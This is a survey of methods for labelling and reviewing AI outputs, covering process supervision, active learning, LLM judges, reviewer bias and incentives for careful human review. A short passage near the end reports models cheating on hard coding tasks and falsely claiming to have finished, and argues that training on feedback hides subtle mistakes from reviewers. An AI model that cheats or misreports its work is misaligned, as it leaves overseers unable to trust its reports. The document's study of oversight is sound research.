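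### Summarising books from the bottom up

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so the researchers cut each book into about 200 passages, which the model summarised one at a time. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and kept combining the results until it had one summary of the whole book. The tasks form a tree, with the passages at the leaves and the book at the root.

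To produce the training labels, labellers read a passage or a group of summaries rather than a whole book, and then either wrote a summary (a demonstration) or compared summaries from the model. Each demonstration or set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes. The project used about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. In the time it took to produce these, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

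People first labelled the model's summaries of passages at the start of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, people also labelled the summary that combined them, which completed the first subtree. They labelled tasks from the whole tree only later. This order saves human time because a higher summary can only be as good as the ones it combines. Labellers also agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Wu and colleagues say they decided ad hoc when to move up, based on whether the model seemed good enough at the earlier tasks.

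To test the models, labellers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Models trained on the full tree had learned from all the earlier labels plus new ones, but did only about as well as models trained on the first subtree alone. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The best model earned a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries, but on average its summaries were much worse than those people wrote.

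Labels near the root may still be useful, because the full-tree training had other problems. Summarising passages makes up about nine tenths of the tasks in a tree, but only about a third of those in full-tree training. The best full-tree model got better at combining summaries but worse at summarising passages. Wu and colleagues also did little to tune their largest models, and could not rule out a programming error or chance as an explanation for their results. But they noticed that more training on passages usually led to better summaries one level up, though they did not measure this systematically.

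Labels on parts can also miss mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Labellers judged each summary against the text the model had received, so a labeller might have approved this mistake.

The kind of label mattered as well as the level. On passages, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and each comparison took people about a third as long as a demonstration.

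### Labels on steps and labels on answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), also from OpenAI, compared two ways of training a reward model to check solutions to difficult maths problems. Outcome supervision trains the model only on whether each solution is right, while process supervision trains it on which steps are right. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality checks and unfinished work, the researchers trained on about 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions.

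In the main phase of the project, labellers stopped at the first wrong step. Their labels therefore add information to a verdict on the whole solution only when the solution is wrong, by showing where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues argue that this takes people little extra time, because someone who can't look up the answer has to search for a mistake anyway. Their own maths problems are an exception, because software can check the final answers, so verdicts on whole solutions take no human time.

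The researchers tested each reward model by having it pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems. On recent exams in maths, physics and chemistry, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on answers. But the two models learned from different solutions. The answer-trained model had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the step-trained model had a smaller set that the researchers had chosen to be informative and people had labelled.

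A smaller experiment removed this difference. Much smaller models were all trained on the same set of solutions, with the large reward model replacing the human labellers. One series of models learned from the large model's labels for each step, another from its labels for whole solutions, and a third from automatic checks of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model's labels for whole solutions were more useful than the answer checks, because the checks also mark solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

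Uesato and colleagues had earlier compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems and found little difference in final performance. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains this. In their own results, a few step-labelled solutions were about as useful as many answer-labelled ones, and step labels gave better results than answer labels as the number of step-labelled solutions grew.

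### Wrong solutions that look right

To choose which solutions people would label, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem and ranked them with their current best reward model. People then labelled the highest-scoring solutions that had reached a wrong answer. In the main phase, the researchers repeated this ten times and retrained the reward model after each round.

A high score means the reward model rates every step as likely to be correct. If it gives each of ten steps a 98% chance, the score for the whole solution is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%. When the final answer is wrong, at least one of those ten ratings must be badly off, and labeling the steps shows which. If the reward model had given one step a 2% chance and the others 98%, a person's labels would probably only confirm its predictions.

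This rule finds confident mistakes, which a rule based on the reward model's uncertainty would miss. It requires an easy way to tell that the whole output is wrong, even if the reason is unknown. A company could use it for runs where software can test the result, such as code that fails its tests even though the judge approved every step.

The rule changed the make-up of the data. In a first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, people had labelled several alternatives for each step, and 85.1% of the solutions ended correctly. In the main phase, only 13.2% did. Still, 74.1% of the labelled steps in that phase were correct, because even a wrong solution usually starts well. Lightman and colleagues warn that training a reward model on answer labels from these solutions alone would be problematic, since most of the solutions would be labelled incorrect.

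The data also can't show how often GPT-4 made mistakes, even with inverse-probability weighting, because most solutions had no chance of review.

Testing the rule with human labellers would have cost too much, so the researchers again used the large reward model to label solutions. They trained a small selector model on one solution per problem and had it score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions they then chose for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong ones, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. They estimated that this method was 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection, so it needed about 38% as many labelled solutions for the same performance.

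The gain seemed to shrink at 200 solutions per problem, possibly because the selector was then taking a fifth of those available. The selector also stayed the same throughout the experiment, whereas in the real project it was retrained between rounds of human labelling. When the researchers tried retraining it in the experiment too, the process became unstable and the results were no better. The figure of 2.6 therefore does not measure how much work selection saved the human labellers.

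### When a reasoning model supplies the labels

Because human step labels are expensive, later projects turned to automatic ones. One method has a model complete a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This method needs no human labelers, but its labels depend on which model writes the completions, and it is poor at locating the first mistake. Other projects ask a strong language model to find that mistake directly.

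*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the second approach with selection. Its method, ActPRM, trains a reward model with many output layers, each of which estimates the chance that a step is correct. A step counts as uncertain if the average estimate lies between 5% and 95%, or if the estimates differ by more than a small amount. If any step up to the first predicted mistake is uncertain, the reasoning model QwQ-32B labels the whole solution step by step. The reward model trains only on the labelled solutions.

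In a controlled test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM needed half the labels to match the performance of a model trained on all of them. Duan and colleagues then applied it to about 1.06 million new solutions, and it sent 563,030 of them to QwQ-32B for labeling. The resulting reward model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an earlier reward model of the same size, scored 73.5%. Duan and colleagues estimate that ActPRM's labels cost 6% as much as that model's.

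Most of that saving comes from how ActPRM labels solutions, rather than from how it chooses which ones to label. The 6% compares the estimated amounts of text that language models generated to produce the labels. If ActPRM had labelled its whole pool instead of 53% of it, the figure would have been about 11%. The developers of the earlier model had labelled 860,000 solutions by two automatic methods, one of which generates a lot of text because it uses repeated completions, and then discarded the 40% on which the methods disagreed. ActPRM's labelling procedure reduced the amount of generated text by a factor of about nine, and selection reduced it by a further factor of about two.

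The same study shows how much the source of the labels can matter. A model trained on 860,000 solutions with labels from repeated completions scored 28.9%, while one trained on OpenAI's human labels, with less than a tenth as many solutions, scored 56.5%. In the controlled test, ActPRM reached 67.3% with about 50,000 solutions labeled by QwQ-32B. The solutions also came from different models and covered a different range of problems, so we can't conclude from these scores that QwQ-32B labels steps better than people do.

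Halving the number of solutions to label could save human reviewers either more or less than half their time. ActPRM looks for uncertain steps but requests labels starting from the solution's first step, so a person would have to read everything up to the first mistake. If uncertain solutions take longer to read than the others, reviewers would save less than half their time.

### Choosing how general a question to ask

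All these methods fix the kind of label in advance and choose only which outputs receive it. In *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (Hu, Lipton and colleagues, 2018), the learner chooses both. The method trains an image classifier by asking people yes/no questions, which can be general ("Is it a dog?") or specific ("Is it a poodle?"). After each answer, the learner can ask a more specific question about the same image, or move on to another image and leave the first with a partial label such as "dog".

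A partial label trains the classifier to raise the total probability of the classes that remain possible, without favouring any of them. The table shows how useful such labels were on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Some images had exact labels, and the rest had either no label or a more general one. Accuracy was 44.1% when every image had an exact label.

| Images with exact labels | No label for the rest | Rest labelled one level up | Rest labelled two levels up | Rest labelled four levels up |
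|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.5% | 39.8% | 37.1% | 31.0% |
| 40% | 35.1% | 43.0% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| 80% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 44.9% | 42.3% |

When exact labels were scarce, labels one level up closed most of the gap to full labelling. Labels four levels up helped little, and accuracy was slightly lower with them than without them when there were many exact labels.

Hu and colleagues then let the learner choose its questions. The baseline picked images at random and asked questions that split the remaining classes evenly until only one was left. After about 250,000 questions, 30% of the number it needed to label every image, the baseline reached 31.0% accuracy. With the same number of questions, choosing uncertain images but keeping the baseline's questions made almost no difference. Choosing the questions for random images raised accuracy to between 33.6% and 35.3%, and the best rule for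 choosing both reached 39.1%. Labelling the whole collection took about 42% fewer questions when the learner chose both.

The best rules tended to pick easy images, contrary to the usual advice in active learning. An image that the learner has narrowed down to two classes takes one more question to settle, while one with sixteen equally likely classes takes four, so a person could settle four easy images in the time it takes to settle one hard one. But a learner that favors easy images may waste its budget on ones it would have classified correctly anyway. When the researchers turned all the images of two classes plain white or plain black, these rules used up those images first.

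These experiments used existing labels as the answers and counted every question as the same amount of work. That is reasonable for images, which people take in at a glance. An agent's run takes much longer to read than to label, so a reviewer should usually answer every question about it in one sitting.

### One decision that settles many

Labeling a larger unit can be better if its label also determines the labels of its parts. *SPAMming Labels* (Cetintas, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2024) uses this to label videos for training software that tracks people. The system, SPAM, detects people in single frames, joins the detections into short tracks, then repeatedly merges these into longer ones. At each level, it sends its least certain decisions to a human and keeps its own predictions for the rest.

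If someone confirms that two 128-frame tracks show the same person, one click settles the identity in up to 256 frames. Cetintas and colleagues therefore give half the labeling budget for MOT17, a set of street videos, to the last three of ten levels, which join tracks over 128 to 512 frames. The three levels before those get 30%, and the first four share the remaining 20%.

On MOT17, tracking software trained on these labels, which took 3.3% of the clicks needed for full human labels, did slightly better than software trained on the full labels. On two harder datasets, where SPAM used 10% and 20% of the clicks, one of two trackers did about as well as with full labels and the other did somewhat worse. Much of this performance required no human labels of the target videos, because SPAM first learned from computer-generated videos and then from its own predictions. In a separate test on MOT17,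 one tracker scored 50.5 on a standard measure without any human decisions, 52.5 with 3.3% of the clicks and 52.6 with full labels. Cetintas and colleagues did not compare their division of the budget with other divisions, so these results don't show that half is the right share for the top levels.

A "fail" on an agent's whole run doesn't settle the labels of its parts in this way, but a label on one part can settle the labels of others. If a reviewer finds that an agent took its figures from the wrong year's accounts, every chart based on those figures is wrong too. Such an error is best labelled at the subtask level, because one judgement there replaces many.

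### Asking users before the work begins

People can also guide a model at the nodes of a tree before there is any output to judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) applies this to users who want a website but can't specify it as a professional would. A language model breaks the request down into a tree of decisions, such as how to display search results. At each leaf, the user selects or ranks a few options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The model adds the answer to a running summary of the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, it writes a requirements document for the website.

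Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 37 websites. For each one, they compiled a detailed list of requirements to represent what the user really wanted. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user, and an LLM judge measured what share of the requirements appeared in the final document.

| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
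|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of 54%, compares the tree with free conversation for Gemini, which did worse than asking no questions. The tree's improvement over the coding tool was 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. The finished websites also improved with the tree. An LLM judge found that they met 66% of the same requirements, compared with 34% without questions.

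With GPT-5, the score rose as the user answered questions at more nodes, so part of the benefit may come from asking more questions. The scores measure how many requirements the document met, but not how long the user spent on each one. A simulated user with a complete list of requirements can also answer more easily than a person who has never thought about most of them. Zhou and colleagues also use the answers as a reward signal to train the model that asks the questions, so each answer is both an instruction and a training label.

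## When the judge or the reviewer is wrong

Sending people the outputs a judge is uncertain about works well if the judge is uncertain wherever it is wrong and people label those outputs correctly. The first condition fails in the running example. If the company reviewed only the 1,000 runs marked "doubtful", it could find at most 500 of the 590 failures, because the other 90 (15%) are marked "fine".

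### Confident mistakes

Training a model on LLM labels can make it more confident in its mistakes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compares classifiers trained to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. With human labels, 2% to 14% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 90%, depending on the underlying language model. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from the open-weight model Qwen3.5. The sets of LLM labels were more than six times as large, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a moderator who checked only the low-confidence comments would see a smaller share of the errors.

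Even real ambiguity doesn't always make a model uncertain. One sarcastic comment in the study combined a saying about accepting people as they are with *Leitkultur*, a German term for the idea that immigrants should adopt the dominant culture. The sarcasm could be aimed at either idea. The classifiers nearly always chose the same wrong reading with 88% to 94% confidence, whether they had learned from people, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5.

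### Judges that make the same mistakes

The company could add two more judges and have people review every run that any of the three flags. Suppose each judge misses 15% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.15³ ≈ 0.3% of failures, or about 2 of the 590. If they all miss the same failures, about 90 still go unflagged, as many as with one judge.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured how much real judges overlap. They had 32 language models answer three sets of questions about language inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Many people had already answered each question, often disagreeing, so the target was the split of their answers, for example 60%, 30% and 10%. The researchers compared the split of the models' answers with this target and asked how many randomly chosen people would have come equally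 close.

The 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the set of questions. Extrapolating from the same data, Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

As with steps in one run, the reason is that averaging cancels unrelated errors but not shared ones. If the judges' errors were unrelated, averaging 32 of them would leave about 3% of a single judge's error variance. In this study, it left 34% to 44%.

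In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 made the same kind of error. Both labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, GPT-5.2 by 49 percentage points and Qwen3.5 by 55. A company that skipped human review whenever the two models agreed would have accepted many of these errors.

A panel of judges therefore benefits from members that make different mistakes. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. To make such swaps, a company needs human labels that show which judges make the same mistakes. The tests used short texts, and judges' mistakes may overlap more or less on long runs.

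### Mistakes that survive training

The share of failures that the judge misses can grow as the agent improves. Suppose the company trains its agent to earn good marks from the judge. Failures among doubtful runs fall from 500 to 100, but the 90 failures that the judge marks "fine" remain, because nothing in the training discourages them. Reviewing only doubtful runs would now miss 90 of 190 failures, or 47%.

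Bowkis and colleagues make the same argument about human reviewers. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to the people judging it. It removes the mistakes they notice, so most of the remaining ones are of kinds they overlook. For example, suppose an agent makes 50 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones remain.

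| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle mistakes | 50 | 45 |
| Mistakes that reviewers catch | 50 | 9 |
| Mistakes that reviewers miss | 50 | 41 |

The number of mistakes halves, but the number reviewers report falls by 82%, so the agent seems to have improved much more than it has. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could make the remaining mistakes even harder to spot.

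They also expect agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent testing whether another model is scheming might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the other model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not check for it, even though it is easy to fix.

The argument applies to tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and it is weaker where software can check the result. Bowkis and colleagues support it with reasoning rather than an experiment. They cite tests of current models on very hard or impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. These figures show that models sometimes try to appear successful. But the testers caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many mistakes reviewers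 miss.

### What random review can and cannot find

The usual protection against confident judge errors is to review some outputs at random, giving every output a known minimum chance of selection. Under the Neyman split, people read 257 of the 9,000 runs the judge marked fine and find about 2.6 failures on average. If a new version of the agent tripled the failure rate among these runs to 3%, they would find about 7.7, while a company that reviewed only doubtful runs would miss the change. A company that uses the Neyman split and investigates whenever reviewers find six or more failures would detect the change in nearly four out of five such samples. When nothing has changed, about one sample in twenty would trigger a false alarm.

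Random review can't reveal a failure that the reviewer doesn't recognise. If the true failure rate is 5.9% and reviewers miss 30% of failures, their estimate will settle at 4.1%, however many runs they read. Using the human labels to correct the judge doesn't help, because it moves the judge's estimate towards the same wrong figure.

Reviewers also fail some runs that are fine. If s is the share of failures they catch and f is the share of good runs they wrongly fail, then

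true failure rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

With s at 70% and f at 2%, reviewers report a failure rate of 6.0%. This is almost exactly right, but only because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel. Nearly a third of the reported failures are false, and an engineer who tried to fix those would waste a lot of time.

To estimate s and f for the formula, the company has to give reviewers some runs whose correct verdict it already knows. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more demanding version for research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them. Such tests measure how well people find the planted errors, but they are weaker evidence of how well people find errors that nobody has thought of planting.

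### Hard cases and noisy labels

Selecting outputs by uncertainty sends reviewers the cases on which people are least reliable. In the TikTok study, two annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of comments about contested topics, but on over 90% of comments about clear-cut ones. If every comment has a correct label and annotators make mistakes independently, about one label in four is wrong at 62% agreement, compared with about one in 20 at 90%.

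Having three people label each contested comment and taking the majority vote would lower the error rate from about 25% to 16%, at three times the cost. Near-ties can still be useful for training a reward model, but a company that acts on individual verdicts needs more than one opinion on each near-tie.

Splitting a question in two can also reduce noise. When annotators in the TikTok study decided in one step whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, their agreement in a pilot was only 0.175, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar measure.

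For estimating a failure rate, though, mistakes on the easy cases can do more damage. If reviewers wrongly fail 2% of good runs, they will report about five false failures among the 257 good ones, twice the number of real failures. Each counts for 35 runs, so they raise the estimated failure rate by about 1.8 percentage points. A second opinion on every "fail" in this group would take only about eight more reviews. The company should mix in a few runs that passed, so that the second reviewer can't guess the first verdict.

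### Reviewers who see the model's answer

People also judge an output differently when they know a model's assessment of it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban that most people can't answer without help. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right.

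Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 56% to 71%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made no significant difference overall, but it improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs a separate test.

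Reviewers had better conditions in the second study. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers first saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and half also received a list of points to check. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave that paid $15 for each correct answer. The list didn't help.

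Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the two main groups, and two of the ten outscored all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the answer helps, but seeing it had no clear benefit either.

Both studies used models from 2023 and people without expertise in the subjects. The effect was larger in a study of a more subjective task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators to label themes in conversations, such as reasons for getting a vaccine. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. When the annotators couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, they chose 40% of the themes it had suggested. When they could see the suggestions, they chose 81% to 87% of them, and telling them that the suggestions came from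 an AI system made little difference.

GPT-4 scored much higher when its answers were graded against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the independent labels, even though the answers were the same. The independent annotators applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to four excerpts, while one group that saw suggestions applied it to 19.

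Agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out influence from the model. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five annotators accepted rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. Some of the suggestions may have been improvements, since the themes are open to interpretation, but the study could not have measured the model's influence without an independent group.

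The company should therefore hide the judge's marks from its reviewers. If reviewers who see the mark "fine" overlook half of the failures in that group, they miss the confident errors that random review is meant to find. Hiding the marks may not slow reviewers down. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

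### Paying for careful work

A reviewer who can see the judge's mark may also decide that reading the run isn't worth the effort. Suppose a careful reading always leads to the right verdict but takes effort the reviewer values at $10, and the company pays a bonus for each correct verdict. On runs the judge marked doubtful, a reviewer who guesses is right half the time, so a $20 bonus is enough to make careful reading worthwhile. On runs marked fine, a reviewer who always answers "pass" is right 99% of the time, so the bonus would have to be $1,000.

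*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this problem affects every payment rule based only on accuracy. If pay is proportional to the number of correct answers, then as the AI system's error rate p falls, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. Paying for high overall accuracy, or for agreement with other reviewers, may slow the growth but can't stop it. Random spot checks don't solve the problem either, because the AI system got most of the checked outputs right.

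Their solution is to plant errors on purpose. With probability ρ, a reviewer receives a sentinel task, for which the AI system's answer is deliberately wrong and the company knows the right one. The reviewer earns a bonus b for correcting it. For someone who simply wants to maximise pay minus the cost of effort, the best effort level e satisfies

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e).

Here q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is what that extra effort costs the reviewer. The error rate p doesn't appear, so the incentive stays the same however good the AI system becomes. If one in ten of the runs marked "fine" is a planted failure, a $100 bonus for catching it justifies a $10 reading. The company pays $10 per run on average instead of nearly $1,000.

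Planting more tasks makes reviewers work harder, but it yields fewer useful labels because planted tasks provide no information about how often the agent really fails. Money spent on bonuses also can't pay for more reviews. Yin and colleagues therefore choose the share of planted tasks, the bonus and the review probabilities together. Under their simplest assumptions, with the share of planted tasks fixed, the best plan spends as much on bonuses as on basic pay. As in earlier designs, it reviews each output with probability proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, but the payments determine how many outputs the company can afford to review.

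In tests with survey and protein data, this plan needed about 70% to 80% less money than the alternatives for the same precision. However, the researchers simulated the reviewers, assuming that the chance of catching an error rises in proportion to effort and that the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. The estimate also divides by the chance that a reviewer catches an error, so it will be biased if the company gets that chance wrong.

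Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or they will read carefully only when they suspect a test. Yin and colleagues suggest planting real mistakes that people have already corrected, which look more natural than invented ones but are harder to obtain in large numbers. Paying reviewers can increase only their effort, though. In the second wave of the study with GPT-4, the freelancers could earn a bonus for accuracy and still became more confident in wrong answers.

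### Whether selected human labels are worth their price

If human labels are noisy, expensive and hard to keep independent, a company may do better to buy many LLM labels. The TikTok study tested this for training data. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, for four small language models trained on different sets of labels. "Selected" means the method picked comments by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the classifier is about the label.

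| Training labels | Labelling cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, selected | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

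Selection by entropy had a slightly higher average score than random selection over the whole course of labelling (0.658 compared with 0.647), but none of the four selection methods in the study was reliably better than random. One reason may be that an LLM had already removed the comments that weren't about immigration, which left less for selection to do.

The large set of GPT-5.2 labels gave the best scores on every model except german-bert, where human labels scored higher. With 3,800 labels from each source, GPT-5.2's labels worked about as well as human labels or better. Each human label in these training sets came from a single crowdworker, so these results compare GPT-5.2 with ordinary human labels, not the best that people can produce.

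The result also depends on the LLM and the question. With Qwen3.5, the large set of labels was only about as good as the human ones. When GPT-5.2 judged hostility in one step instead of answering the two separate questions, all four models scored lower after training on 3,800 of its labels. The share of comments labelled hostile ranged from 22% to 32%, depending on the LLM and how it was used. The researchers could tell which version worked best only because several people had labelled each of 1,200 other comments.

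Human labels may therefore be more useful for checking an LLM than for training a classifier. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test that needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 examples. It sets aside each person in turn and compares how well that person and the LLM agree with the others. The LLM wins if it does at least as well as the person, after an allowance for its lower cost. If it wins against at least half of the people, the test supports using it in their place.

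At least one LLM passed the test on nine of ten datasets. Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs and four ways of prompting them, so this doesn't mean that a typical LLM would pass that often. An LLM can also pass by sharing the annotators' mistakes, because the test measures agreement with people.

Getting three verdicts on each of 100 runs would take 75 of the company's 100 hours. If it drew those runs from the ones marked "fine", they would contain one failure on average. A judge that always answered "pass" would agree with careful reviewers on the other 99 and could easily pass the basic test. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for such unbalanced labels, but any version needs examples of failures to show whether a judge can recognise them.
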